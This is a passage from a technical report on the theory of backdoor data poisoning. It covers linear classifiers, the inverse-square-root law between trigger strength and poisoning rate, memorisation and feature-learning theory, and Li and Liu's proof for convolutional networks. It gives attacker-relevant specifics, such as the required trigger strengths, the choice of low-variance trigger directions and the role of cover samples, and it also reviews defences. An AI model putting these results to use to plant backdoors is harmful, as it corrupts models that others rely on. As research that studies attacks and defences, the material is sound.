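The equations of Flynn and colleagues imply that h equals ρ·b·α times this residual. Adding up gradient steps gave the same structure in the first section of this report. A stronger trigger gives each poisoned sample more pull per unit of residual, but it also makes the sample easier to fit, which leaves a smaller residual. At strength 1 the residual is large but the trigger has little pull. At strength 20 the classifier fits the poisoned samples with very little weight on v.

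The peak therefore appears only if the trigger's strength at test time is fixed, for example by the size of a sticker on a road sign. This agrees with earlier experiments in which Turner's and Barni's groups trained with faint triggers and tested with stronger ones.

The logistic loss has no such simple formula. Flynn and colleagues prove that the alignment is still largest at some finite strength and eventually shrinks at least as fast as (log α)/α. They obtain the same qualitative result in the limit where samples far outnumber dimensions.

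### Clean accuracy and low-variance directions

In this model, a stronger trigger does less damage to clean accuracy than a weaker one. The poisons are class −1 samples labeled 1, so they pull the class weight in the wrong direction. As the trigger gets stronger, their residual shrinks, which weakens this pull. The class alignment therefore rises, from 0.452 to 0.485 in the illustration.

A larger class alignment would not matter if everything else in the classifier's output grew with it. Clean accuracy depends on the ratio

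$$\frac{w\cdot\mu}{\sqrt{w^{\top}\Sigma w}},$$

which stays the same if all the weights double. But with limited data, w also contains random errors that do not grow with the class alignment. When the class part of w grows and this noise stays about the same, the ratio improves. With unlimited data the noise would disappear and, for strong triggers, clean accuracy would no longer depend on the strength.

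Flynn and colleagues estimated that, for aeroplanes and cars in CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions and about 9,600 training images), the noise contributed about 20% of the variance of the classifier's output, the class direction 80% and the trigger less than 1%. They treat the noise as fixed, although in their equations it can also change with the trigger.

The direction of the trigger enters the formula only through b. If v is a principal direction of the data, with variance s² within each class, then b = τ/(λ + τs²). Weight on v adds noise to the output on clean images in proportion to s², so training discourages it less where s² is small. For a given strength, the most effective trigger points in the direction of lowest variance, which is also where the bounds of Wang and colleagues are most favourable to the attacker. In the illustration, halving b roughly halves the alignment at strength 1,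 but lowers it by only about 5% at strength 20, because the classifier then fits the poisons almost completely with either value of b.

Flynn and colleagues tested the theory on the same two classes, with 5% poisoning and a 2×2 corner patch as the trigger. They varied the trigger's strength in training from 0 to 1.5 and kept it at 0.5 at test time. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a strength of 0.5 changes each of the patch's twelve colour values by about 0.14. For logistic regression, clean accuracy rose with training strength, while the attack success rate rose and then fell. The results closely matched both the theory's predictions and the results on artificial Gaussian data with the same means and covariance.

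A ResNet-18, trained 25 times on different splits of the data, showed the same two patterns. Another test pointed the trigger along each of 20 principal directions of the images, and the attack worked best along those with low variance. The qualitative results therefore hold for at least one deep network with two classes. But the theory doesn't predict that network's curves, and the same shapes could have a different cause in a deep network.

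### The inverse-square-root law

In many attacks the trigger is equally strong in training and at test time. Its effect on the output is then α times h, which gives, by the report's own derivation from the formula above,

$$\alpha h(\alpha)=\frac{A\alpha^2}{B+C\alpha^2}.$$

This grows steadily with α and levels off at A/C, so the peak disappears. In the illustration, the limit is 1.487. At this limit, the class features alone give a triggered sample of the other class an average output of −0.487, and the trigger adds the 1.487 needed to reach the label 1.

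When the poisoning rate is small, both A and C are nearly proportional to ρ. The effect then depends on ρ and α only through the product ρα²:

$$\alpha h(\alpha)\approx\frac{b\,(1+2a)\,\rho\alpha^2}{(1+a)\,(1+b\,\rho\alpha^2)}.$$

To keep the effect the same at a lower poisoning rate ρ, the attacker must keep ρα² constant, so the required trigger strength α grows as 1/√ρ. With a quarter as many poisoned samples, the trigger must be twice as strong.

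For the average triggered sample to cross the decision boundary, the trigger's effect must exceed the class alignment. Inserting the formula of Flynn and colleagues for the class alignment turns this into α² > (1 − 2ρ)a/C. With a = b = 1, the required strengths are:

| Poisoning rate | Required strength |
|---|---|
| 5% | 3.0 |
| 1% | 7.0 |
| 0.1% | 22 |
| 0.01% | 71 |

In the two-weight example, by contrast, a single dirty-label poison was enough in the limit, at any poisoning rate. That example had no penalty on large weights and no noise in the data. Here the penalty and the noise both limit the weight on the trigger, and the poisons must overcome them.

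The same product also affects the speed of training. The error shared by the poisoned samples has an eigenvalue of mα² when the loss is a sum over samples, and ρα² when it is an average. In this model, a trigger that is too faint for its poisoning rate is therefore learned slowly and has a weak effect at the end of training.

Granziol and Flynn (2025), in *A Linear Approach to Data Poisoning*, had already found this dependence in a simpler model. Their inputs are pure noise with no class feature, and training and test triggers are equally strong. As the penalty on the weights goes to zero, they give the average effect of the trigger as

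$$\frac{2\rho\alpha^2}{1+\rho\alpha^2}.$$

This also saturates and depends only on ρα². The later formula gives half this value when a = 0 and b = 1, which seems correct because the output for a very strong trigger should approach the label 1, not 2. The factor of two does not affect the law.

Granziol and Flynn compared their theory with a ResNet-18 on ImageNet and with linear regression on handwritten digits. In both, the attack success rate rose steeply with the poisoning rate and then levelled off. This plateau is consistent with the saturation their theory predicts, but many other theories would predict it too. Testing the square-root prediction would require measuring the necessary strength at several poisoning rates.

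They also found that a stronger penalty on the weights tended to make the attack more successful at settings similar to those for handwritten digits, with a poisoning rate of about 1%. Cinà and colleagues had found the opposite effect on how fast models learn a backdoor. One possible reason is that the penalty reduces the random errors in the weights as well as the weight on the trigger. This model also has no class feature that the trigger must overcome.

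### Minimisers and fixed features

The formulas for linear classifiers describe the minimiser of the training loss, which is unique when the loss includes the penalty. Any training method that reaches it gives the same classifier, so the formulas do not give the order of learning. Flynn and colleagues prove that a single training step on the poisoned data, starting from the best classifier for the clean samples alone, lowers the class alignment. They do not analyse later steps.

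The kernel equation describes the whole course of training, but only for features that never change. If the initial features barely respond to the trigger, the trigger's eigenvalue stays small throughout training. A real network can learn a trigger detector, such as the first-layer filters that Gu and colleagues found in their digit network. The required trigger strength may then depend on the poisoning rate differently, so the inverse-square-root law is established only for linear models.

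## What theories of memorisation and feature learning contribute, 2017 to 2026

Models with fixed features cannot explain how a network learns to detect a trigger. Research on memorisation and feature learning covers networks whose features change during training. Most of it concerns ordinary data or accidental labelling errors, but much of it also applies to backdoors, because a dirty-label poison is a mislabelled sample with a shared pattern added.

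What matters for a backdoor is whether the network fits a patched truck labelled "bird" by memorising that truck or by learning the patch.

### Wrong labels without a trigger

Networks tend to fit ordinary labelling errors late. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) randomised between 20% and 80% of the labels in CIFAR-10 and in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted most of the training set, then fell as it fitted the random labels. They conclude that networks learn patterns shared by many samples before they memorise individual samples.

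They also found that fitting time increased with training set size, and much more steeply when some of the images were pure noise. Each noise image has to be memorised separately, whereas a new photograph mostly repeats patterns that the network has to learn anyway. In the experiments of Li and colleagues, by contrast, the loss on poisoned samples fell faster when there were more of them, which is consistent with the network learning one shared pattern and hard to explain by memorisation.

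*Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu et al., 2020) proved that even a linear model fits correct labels first. Its two classes are clouds of points around μ and −μ, and a fraction Δ of the samples get a random label, so about Δ/2 of all labels are wrong. The theorem requires little noise in the points and slightly fewer dimensions than samples. Early in training, the model gets better at predicting the true labels of the mislabelled samples. If training continues indefinitely, it fits every wrong label.

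The proof tracks the residuals, which start out about equal. The gradient at first points roughly along μ because correct labels outnumber wrong ones. As the weights turn towards μ, the residuals of the correctly labelled samples shrink and those of the mislabelled ones grow. The gradient then points mostly at right angles to μ, and in high dimensions there are enough such directions to fit each wrong label separately. A ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped went through the same two phases.

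Many defences against labelling errors rely on this order and keep the samples whose loss is low early in training. Anti-Backdoor Learning flags those same samples as possibly poisoned. Both approaches can work because the patch shared by poisoned samples helps the network fit them early, while a mislabelled truck without a patch shares no such feature with the other errors.

### Memorisation as dependence on one sample

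Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, gave memorisation a formal definition. For a training set S and a sample i with input x_i and label y_i, the memorisation score is

$$\text{mem}(i)=\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid h \text{ trained on } S]-\Pr[h(x_i)=y_i \mid h \text{ trained on } S \text{ without } i],$$

where the probabilities are over the randomness of training. The score is near 1 if the model gives the sample its label only when that sample is in the training set.

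Feldman argues that good learners need to memorise. A class consists of many subpopulations, such as different species of bird in different poses, and some are so rare that only one example appears in the training set. The learner cannot tell whether this example represents a rare subpopulation or is a useless outlier, so it does best to memorise both. In his example, there are 50,000 samples and 50,000 subpopulations, and the frequency of the i-th most common subpopulation is proportional to 1/i. About 17% of the samples are then the only one from their subpopulation. With ten balanced classes, the optimal error is about 15%, and a learner that fits none of these single examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

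This argument gives no reason to memorise an ordinary mislabelled truck, because thousands of other trucks show what its label should be. But we infer that trucks and frogs patched with the trigger form a separate subpopulation, in which every training sample is labelled "bird". A learner that is good at picking up rare subpopulations will also pick up this one.

The memorisation score should also distinguish memorising a poison from learning its trigger. If the network has memorised a patched truck, training without that image brings back the prediction "truck", and the score is near 1. If the network learns the trigger from 499 other poisons, leaving this one out changes almost nothing, and the score is near 0. A successful backdoor therefore involves very little memorisation in Feldman's sense.

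Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, estimated memorisation scores on real data. They trained 2,000 networks on random 70% subsets of ImageNet and, for each image, compared the networks trained with it to those trained without it. About 32% of the images had a score of at least 0.3. Removing these images lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 for removing the same number of random images.

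They also found 1,641 pairs of training and test images in which including the training image raised the probability of a correct prediction on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. For 1,298 test images, only one training image had such an effect. So a network can learn something from one example and apply it to a new image, which makes it less surprising that a few dozen poisoned samples suffice.

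When Feldman and Zhang retrained only the last layer on fixed features, their method completely failed to detect the memorised samples. Most memorisation therefore seems to happen in the deeper representation, so a model that trains only the last layer does not capture it.

*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends this theory, arguing that memorising rare samples can also help a model handle new combinations of features. A backdoor depends on such a combination, since the trigger must work on images that never carried it in training. A survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), cautions that it is unclear how well the theoretical settings represent typical data sets.

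Results also depend on how memorisation is measured. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) measures how accurately a network can predict random labels attached to its training images. On CIFAR-100, this accuracy did not correlate with Feldman's score. According to the paper, this is because Feldman's score depends on how well the model generalises from the other samples, while random labels have no connection to the images. That dependence is an advantage for studying backdoors, where the question is whether the other poisoned samples are enough for the model to learn the label.

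Architecture also affects memorisation. *Batch Normalization Amplifies Memorization and Privacy Risks* (2026) studied networks trained on data with 10% of the labels wrong. Mislabelled samples had a consistently high influence on their own predictions in networks with batch normalisation, a common rescaling step between layers. This influence varied much more in networks without batch normalisation. The ResNets in many backdoor experiments use it, so they could probably have memorised the poisoned samples easily.

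### Signal and noise in a two-layer network

Theorists mathematically compare the two ways of fitting a sample on an artificial data set in which each input has two patches. One patch contains the class signal yμ, where y = ±1 is the true class and μ is a fixed vector. The other contains random noise ξ_i, whose d coordinates are independent and each have variance σ². The model is a small convolutional network with a fixed second layer. Each neuron multiplies both patches by the same weight vector w and passes on only positive results (ReLU).

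Cao, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Benign Overfitting in Two-layer Convolutional Neural Networks*, found a sharp transition in such networks that depends on the strength of the signal relative to the noise. If the signal is strong enough, gradient descent brings both the training loss and the test loss close to zero. If not, the network still fits the training set, but the test loss stays high. This result is for networks whose neurons raise the ReLU output to a power q greater than 2. *Benign Overfitting for Two-layer ReLU Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) extended the analysis to the ordinary ReLU and to data with flipped labels, where the test error can come close to the share of flipped labels.

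Han, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Label Noise in the Feature Learning Process*, followed the whole course of training with flipped labels. Like the earlier papers, they split each neuron's weights into the starting value, a part along the signal and a part along each sample's noise:

$$w = w_0 \pm g\,\frac{\mu}{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}+\sum_{i=1}^{n}u_i\,\frac{\xi_i}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

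The sign depends on which class the neuron supports. The number g measures how far the neuron has learned the class signal, and u_i how far it has memorised sample i. If r_i is the size of sample i's residual and η includes the division by the number of neurons, one step of gradient descent changes them by

$$\Delta g=\frac{\eta}{n}\lVert\mu\rVert^2\Big(\sum_{\text{correct}}r_i-\sum_{\text{mislabelled}}r_i\Big),\qquad \Delta u_i=\frac{\eta}{n}\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2\,r_i .$$

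The sums run over the samples whose signal activates the neuron. The formula for u_i holds for neurons that respond to ξ_i and support the sample's given label.

Noise vectors are usually longer than the signal, since ‖ξ_i‖² is about σ²d. The signal can still grow faster because many samples contribute to it. At the start every residual is about 1/2, and about half of the samples activate a given neuron through their signal. If a fraction τ of the labels is wrong, the ratio of the two growth rates is, by this report's calculation,

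$$\frac{\Delta g}{\Delta u_i}\approx\frac{1-2\tau}{2}\,n\,\text{SNR}^2,\qquad \text{SNR}=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sigma\sqrt d}.$$

The signal grows faster when n·SNR² is greater than 2/(1 − 2τ). Han and colleagues assume that n·SNR² stays of constant order as the problem grows, which keeps signal and noise on the same scale. Their proof works only if that constant is large enough.

Under this assumption they prove that training has two stages. By the end of the first, the network predicts the true class of every sample, including the mislabelled ones, so a loss threshold of log 2 perfectly separates correctly labelled samples from mislabelled ones. In the second stage, the correctly labelled samples have small residuals, so the noise parts of the mislabelled samples catch up with the signal, and the network memorises a constant fraction of the wrong labels.

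They also prove that when test images reuse noise from the training images, such as a distracting background, the final test error is at least half the smaller of the two classes' flip rates. The network's memorised response to the noise can override the class signal.

Experiments showed the same two stages. In an artificial example with 100 samples, 2,000 dimensions and 10% wrong labels, the share of mislabelled samples predicted as their wrong labels first dropped to zero and then rose. A VGG network trained on aeroplanes and cars from CIFAR-10 with 20% flipped labels behaved similarly. Its predictions relied on wings and outlines early in training, and on messy background details later.

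The theorem requires d to exceed n² by a logarithmic factor and a large constant, which is far from practice. For the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10, n² is 2.5 billion, but each image has only 3,072 pixel values. The artificial example, where n² is 10,000, also violates the condition but still shows the two stages, so the condition may be stricter than necessary.

### The trigger as a second signal

Han and colleagues cover only random labelling errors and suggest structured or adversarial errors for future work. The extension to triggers below is this report's inference, not a theorem.

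Suppose m of the n samples are dirty-label poisons and carry the trigger αv in a third patch. Let b be a neuron's response to the trigger. All m poisons push b in the same direction, so for neurons that support the target class and respond to the trigger,

$$\Delta b\approx\eta\,\frac{m}{n}\,\alpha^2 r,\qquad \Delta u_i\approx\eta\,\frac{1}{n}\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2 r,\qquad \frac{\Delta b}{\Delta u_i}\approx\frac{m\,\alpha^2}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2}.$$

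The network learns the trigger at a rate that scales with m/n, where m is the number of poisons and n is the size of the training set. It memorises one sample's noise at a rate that scales with 1/n. Because n cancels out of the ratio, whether the network learns the trigger or memorises the poisons depends on m. The kernel model gave the same ratio for fixed features. At the noise level of the artificial example, ‖ξ_i‖² is about 2,000. If the trigger were as strong as the class signal in that example (α = 20), the network would learn it as fast as one sample's noise with 5 poisons and 15 times as fast with 75.

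Because the whole training set contributes to the class signal, the ratio of the trigger's growth to the class signal's growth depends on the poisoned share, m/n. In this model, that share influences whether the network fits the poisons before or after the clean samples, while the number of poisons, m, determines how it fits them.

The role of trigger strength depends on the activation function. If neurons raise their output to a power q, as in the networks of Cao and colleagues, a response to a pattern z grows at a rate proportional to ‖z‖² times the response to the power q − 1. The initial response is itself proportional to ‖z‖. The time to learn a pattern then scales as 1/‖z‖^q, and the comparison between trigger and noise becomes

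$$m\left(\frac{\alpha}{\lVert\xi_i\rVert}\right)^{q}.$$

If the number of poisoned samples is halved, the trigger must be 41% stronger to compensate with the ordinary ReLU, but only 26% stronger with q = 3. The square-root relation between trigger strength and the number of poisoned samples seen in the linear models therefore does not hold for all networks.

The gradient agreement that Wu and colleagues measured is consistent with the assumption that poisoned samples reinforce one another during training. *Mitigating Memorization In Language Models* (2024) compares memorisation with trigger learning more directly. Language models needed more epochs to memorise randomly altered sequences than to learn sequences with a trigger. Part of the difference may arise because the triggered sequences all continued with the same repeated token, which is much easier to predict than random alterations.

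*Unintended memorisation of unique features in neural networks* (2022) showed that image classifiers can learn a feature that appears in only one training image. They learned it early in training, and dropout (randomly switching off neurons), data augmentation and batch normalisation did not prevent it. The paper calls backdoors fundamentally different because their triggers are optimised to change predictions, but some backdoor triggers, such as a plain corner patch, are not optimised. Still, a measurable response to a feature is much less than a working backdoor.

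*Data-centric NLP Backdoor Defense from the Lens of Memorization* (2024) makes the looser sense of "memorisation" precise by defining a backdoor as memorisation of an element, such as a word, that recurs across training texts. The model has memorised the trigger to degree β if adding it to any text from another class produces the target label with probability at least β, which is close to a definition of attack success. The paper attributes this memorisation to the element's repetition. Similarly, the trigger's growth rate here increases with m.

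If poisons teach a shared pattern, methods that suppress memorisation may not remove a backdoor. Arpit and colleagues found that dropout makes random labels harder to fit without reducing accuracy on real data. Liu and colleagues add a term to the loss that pulls predictions towards the model's earlier ones, which were mostly right for mislabelled samples. If the network fitted a poisoned sample early, those earlier predictions would already be the target class, so the term would reinforce the backdoor.

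*How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization* (2025) analyses a third method, which adds random label noise during training. Signal learning and noise memorisation both grow exponentially at first, but the label noise later keeps memorisation within a constant range while the signal continues to grow. The proof relies on the effect of the random flips on the signal averaging out over many samples. The same averaging should apply to a trigger that appears in enough poisons, so this method too would probably suppress the memorisation of individual poisons without preventing the network from learning the trigger.

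### Simple, strong and spurious features

Other theories concern which of several useful patterns a network relies on. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020), Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph into one image, so that either half predicted the label. The trained networks relied on the digit alone. Simplicity bias is this tendency to rely on the simplest predictive feature, even when a more complex one is just as predictive.

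A patch that always looks the same is simpler than the varied appearance of birds, so the bias toward simple features should help a network learn the trigger. But in the experiment the digit predicted the label of every training image, so the network could fit the training set without using the photographs. A trigger on 1% of the images doesn't help classify the other 99%, so the network must still learn the class features.

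Gradient starvation applies well to clean-label poisons, where the class features use up the residual before the network has learned much about the trigger. In dirty-label poisons the effect reverses, as in the two-weight example. The theorem in *Gradient Starvation* concerns coupled features that help fit the same labels, so it does not cover dirty-label poisons.

Spurious correlations are patterns that predict the label in the training data but do not define the class. In a common example, most waterbirds in the data set appear in front of water and a few in front of land. Sagawa and colleagues argued in 2020 that large models often rely on the background and memorise the few exceptions, because relying on a noisier but genuine feature would require memorising more samples.

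Counting memorised samples helps explain when triggers work. In this report's own calculation, suppose the class features contribute −1 to a poison's output for the target class, and training requires an output of +1. The trigger and the sample's noise must then contribute a total of 2. The shortest weight vector that achieves this splits the total between trigger and noise in the ratio mα² to ‖ξ_i‖², the same ratio as their growth rates. A new triggered image lacks the memorised noise, so the attack succeeds only if the trigger contributes more than 1, which requires mα² > ‖ξ_i‖². With too few poisons to meet this condition, the network still fits all of them, but the attack fails.

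In other respects, spurious backgrounds are less like triggers than the name suggests. A spurious background appears in most images of its class, and those images are correctly labelled, whereas a trigger is rare and, in dirty-label poisons, appears with features of a class other than the labelled one. If anything, the class features correspond to the background, since they predict most labels correctly and the poisons are the exceptions.

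### Telling a trigger from a natural feature

If a network learns a trigger in the same way as other features, the training data may not reveal which features an attacker planted. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that nobody can tell planted features from natural ones without assumptions about the data or the attack. They pasted hats onto cat pictures in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. Adding a hat to other images then made the trained network more likely to classify them as cats. An unaltered data set could plausibly include cats wearing hats, so the hats alone don't reveal an attack.

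An attacker may not even need to alter the training data. Adding a tennis ball to a picture can make an ordinary ImageNet classifier predict "tennis ball", and adding antlers can similarly make a CIFAR-10 classifier predict "deer". These examples make the argument convincing but do not formally prove impossibility.

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a measure that applies equally to triggers and natural features. For a feature φ, let g(k) be the average output, in favour of the given label, on a sample with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other samples with it. The strength of the feature is

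$$s(k)=g(k+1)-g(k),$$

the effect of one more such sample. Because the test sample is never in the training set, the network cannot have memorised it. The measure therefore isolates what the network learned from the shared pattern.

In one study, researchers planted a red square on 1% of CIFAR-10, relabelled those images, and trained 100,000 networks on random halves of the data. The output on poisoned images rose steadily with the number of other poisons in the training half, while the output on clean images did not change. This is good evidence that the networks learned the trigger and did not merely memorise the poisons. We can learn little from this experiment about the effect of the first few poisons, because each half contained about 250 of the 500, and by this report's calculation between roughly 228 and 272 in 95% of the runs.

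Their defence assumes that the trigger is the strongest of the features with the same number of samples. They justify this by noting that g is small without poisons and large with all of them, so it must rise steeply somewhere in between. But the defence works only if g rises steeply at one particular number of poisons. With 5% dirty-label poisons, networks trained on half of the data had already learned the trigger so well that more poisons made no difference, so its measured strength was essentially zero. Training on 30% of the data solved the problem.

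In the eight test settings, removing the highest-scoring samples restored accuracy on triggered images to between 83% and 85%. Before removal, accuracy in one dirty-label setting was 20%. The method is computationally demanding, since each setting required training 100,000 networks.

Other defences make different assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues show how each can fail. One certified defence guarantees that changing a limited number of training samples cannot alter a prediction. It works well only if features found in many samples are enough for good accuracy. Feldman's theory implies that they often are not, because accuracy on each rare subpopulation depends on a few examples. A learner that ignores every pattern with only 75 examples would be safe from a trigger on 75 images, but it would also ignore real subpopulations that rare.

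## The first proof that follows training in a nonlinear network, 2024

The growth rates for triggers in the previous section rest on analogy with theories of ordinary data, but a theorem about triggers themselves already existed. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Backdoor Poisoning Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Li and Liu (2024) proved that gradient descent produces a backdoor in a small network whose features change during training, and that the network learns the trigger before the classes. To their knowledge, theirs was the first analysis of backdoors to follow the learning process of a convolutional network.

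### Images made of patches

The data model comes from *Data Augmentation as Feature Manipulation* (Shen, Bubeck and Gunasekar, 2022), which adapted it from earlier work on ensembles. An image is a list of P patches, and each patch is a vector of d numbers. There are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1, and K class features μ₁, …, μ_K, which are unit vectors at right angles to each other.

Each image has a random label y and one patch containing yμ_k, where μ_k is one of the K features, chosen at random. A second patch contains a random noise vector ξ with a length of about ν. The other patches contain background noise, which is weaker by a factor of P.

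The K features stand for different views of the same class. In an example from Shen and colleagues, some cows face left and others face right. In their analysis, some views are more common than others, and the network learns the common views but memorises images with rare views by fitting their noise. Augmentation that makes all views equally common, such as random flips, lets the network learn all of them. Li and Liu assume that the K views are already equally common.

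The attacker picks m images at random from the non-target class, replaces one background patch in each with the trigger αv, and changes the label to the target class. The vector v again has length one, and α is the trigger strength. Each poisoned image keeps its original class feature and its noise.

The network has C channels, each with one weight vector w_c that it applies to every patch:

$$F(x)=\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\phi(w_c\cdot x_p),\qquad \phi(z)=\tfrac13 z^3 \ \text{ for } |z|\le 1.$$

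For inputs above 1, the activation φ continues as a straight line with slope 1. The network predicts the sign of F. Gradient descent on the logistic loss over the whole training set updates only the vectors w_c, which start at small random values with standard deviation σ₀.

### Three parts of the update

Take the target class to be y = +1 and look at a single channel with weights w. Three kinds of response matter: g_k = w·μ_k to a class feature, b = w·αv to the trigger, and u_i to the noise of sample i, counted as positive when it favours the sample's given label. Let r_i be the size of sample i's residual. If we ignore the small overlaps between noise vectors and everything else, one step of gradient descent changes the responses by

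$$\Delta g_k=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\phi'(g_k)\Big(\sum_{\text{clean, }\mu_k} r_i-\sum_{\text{poisoned, }\mu_k} r_i\Big),$$

$$\Delta b=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\alpha^2\,\phi'(b)\sum_{\text{poisoned}} r_i,\qquad \Delta u_i=\frac{\eta}{n}\,\lVert\xi_i\rVert^2\,\phi'(u_i)\,r_i .$$

The updates have the same structure as those in the signal-and-noise analyses, with a trigger added. The poisoned samples pull the class features in the wrong direction because their labels are flipped. Li and Liu keep this harm small by requiring m to be much smaller than n.

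The new factor is φ′, the slope of the activation. For small responses, φ′(z) = z², so a channel that hardly responds to a pattern also hardly learns it.

### The race between the trigger and the class features

Early in training the output is close to zero and every residual is about 1/2. About n/K images contain any given class feature. Measuring time t as the step size multiplied by the number of steps, and neglecting the poisons' effect on the class features, we get

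$$g'=\frac{1}{2K}\,g^2,\qquad b'=\frac{m\alpha^2}{2n}\,b^2,\qquad u_i'=\frac{\nu^2}{2n}\,u_i^2 .$$

All three equations have the form g′ = c·g². Dividing by g² shows that 1/g falls at the constant rate c, so

$$g(t)=\frac{g(0)}{1-c\,g(0)\,t}.$$

The response stays small for a long time and then grows rapidly near t = 1/(c·g(0)). For example, a response that starts at 0.01 reaches 0.02 after 50% of that time, 0.1 after 90%, and 1 after 99%. Once the response reaches 1, the activation becomes linear and the explosive growth ends.

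A pattern's starting response is proportional to its length, which gives these learning times:

| Pattern | Training images that contain it | Starting response | Learning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One class feature | n/K | σ₀ | 2K/σ₀ |
| Trigger | m | ασ₀ | 2n/(mα³σ₀) |
| Noise of one image | 1 | νσ₀ | 2n/(ν³σ₀) |

The trigger strength is cubed, as in the previous section's scaling with q = 3. Two of the powers come from the gradient, and the third comes from the head start a stronger trigger has.

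The network learns the trigger before the class features if

$$\alpha^3 \gg \frac{n}{mK}.$$

More class features therefore help the attacker, because each of the K features appears in only about 1/K of the clean images, while the trigger appears in every poisoned image. If 100 of 10,000 training images are poisoned and there are ten class features, each feature appears in about 1,000 images, and the trigger must be more than about 2.2 times as strong as a class feature to outweigh it. With 100 class features, each appears in about 100 images, and a trigger of equal strength is enough to match it.

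This agrees with the explanation in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* that the backdoor is the easier task. If the views differ in frequency, as in the work of Shen and colleagues, the same calculation also shows which clean images the network learns before the trigger, though Li and Liu do not make this inference. If a view appears in a share ρ of the images, the network learns it before the trigger when ρ is greater than mα³/n, and after the trigger otherwise.

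Shen and colleagues had already given an intuitive argument, but no proof, that a spurious feature's growth rate depends on how much more often it appears with one label than with the other. A trigger that appears only with the target label is the extreme case. Cover samples slow the attack because they reduce this imbalance. With m poisons and m/2 cover samples from the other class, the trigger's initial growth rate is half what it would be without the cover samples.

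### The theorem

The theorem turns the race into a statement about the trained network. In this report's notation, its conditions are:

1. The class features and the trigger are all at right angles to each other, and each class feature has length one.
2. The number of channels C grows like log d.
3. The patches have very many dimensions, with nP²K ≪ √d.
4. The initial weights are small, and the noise is longer than a class feature but not too long, with 1 ≪ ν ≪ 1/σ₀.
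5. There is enough clean data for each feature, with n at least of order K/σ₀³. The poisons are few, with m ≪ n, and the trigger strength α lies between a constant and a constant times ν.
6. The poisons are numerous or strong enough, with

$$m\,\alpha^2 \gg \frac{n}{K}.$$

The sign ≪ means that the ratio of the two sides goes to zero as d grows. Under these conditions, with high probability, there are two times

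$$T_v\approx\frac{n}{\eta\, m\,\alpha^3\sigma_0}\;<\;T_u\approx\frac{K}{\eta\,\sigma_0},$$

counted in gradient steps and up to constants and logarithmic factors. From T_v on, the attack success rate is close to 100%. From T_u on, clean accuracy is close to 100% too, and the network fits every training sample, clean or poisoned.

A companion theorem shows that the same network trained on clean data reaches high clean accuracy after a time of the same order T_u, while its attack success rate stays close to zero. The poisons therefore hardly delay learning of the clean task, which makes them difficult to notice from the clean loss.

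Condition 6 requires a large Kα² because m must be much smaller than n. Kα² must be much greater than 100 at a poisoning rate of 1%, and much greater than about 670 at the 0.15% rate that Turner and colleagues used. The theorem therefore explains the success of attacks with few poisoned samples only when the clean data are varied, the trigger is strong, or both.

By this report's own calculation, the conditions also rule out memorisation. Conditions 4 and 5 make n/K much greater than ν³, so condition 6 makes mα³ much greater than ν³ too. According to the table of learning times, the network then learns both the trigger and the class features long before it could memorise any image by its noise. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the smallest number of poisons that works, because that number depends on when memorisation takes over.

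Condition 6 is sufficient for a backdoor but probably not necessary. A backdoor may still form if the network learns the trigger more slowly than the classes. As in the two-weight example, the residuals of the poisons rise once the network has learned the classes, so the poisons then contribute more to learning the trigger. If the network still learns the trigger faster than the noise, the backdoor should form after the network has learned the clean task.

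### Why the theorem squares the strength

The trigger wins the early race when α³ is well above n/(mK), but condition 6 requires α² to be well above it. Since α is at least a constant, the squared condition implies the cubed one, and it is stricter when the trigger is strong. If n/(mK) = 10, α must be well above 2.2 for the trigger to win the race and well above 3.2 for the theorem to apply. The theorem therefore doesn't cover some triggers that are strong enough to win the early race.

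The stricter condition comes from the last part of the proof, which covers training after the network has learned both the trigger and the class features. The network's responses to both are then of order 1 or more, where the activation is no longer cubic. The head start no longer multiplies the growth rate, and only the two powers of α from the gradient remain.

### How flipped labels keep the trigger in control

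A backdoor could in principle fade as training continues. A triggered image of the non-target class contains both its class feature and the trigger, which pull the output in opposite directions. The attack succeeds only while B, the total output from the trigger, is greater than G, the total output from the class feature summed over channels. Far more training images contain a class feature than contain the trigger.

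The flipped labels limit how far G can grow. A clean sample has residual r(G), and a poisoned one has r(B − G), where r(z) = 1/(1 + e^z) as before. If the poisons are spread evenly over the features, G can grow only while

$$(n-m)\,r(G)\;>\;m\,r(B-G).$$

If the network had not learned the trigger at all, so that B = 0, growth would stop at G = log((n − m)/m). That is about 2.9 at a poisoning rate of 5% and 4.6 at 1%. To fit the clean images any better, the network has to raise B first. When both outputs are large, the inequality becomes approximately

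$$G<\tfrac12\Big(B+\log\frac{n}{m}\Big).$$

In the long run, B is therefore at least about twice G. Dirty-label poisons also gave a ratio of two in the largest-margin limit of the two-weight example.

The inequality alone does not guarantee success, since it still allows G to exceed B while both are small. Li and Liu close this gap by induction. When the network has just learned the class features, the trigger is ahead because it won the race. After that, each step changes the class-feature response by much less than the trigger response, with a ratio of at most order

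$$\frac{n}{mK\alpha^2}+\frac{1}{K\alpha^2}.$$

Condition 6 makes this ratio small. The lemma shows that the largest class-feature response exceeds the largest trigger response by at most a logarithmic factor, and that B − G stays positive for every class feature.

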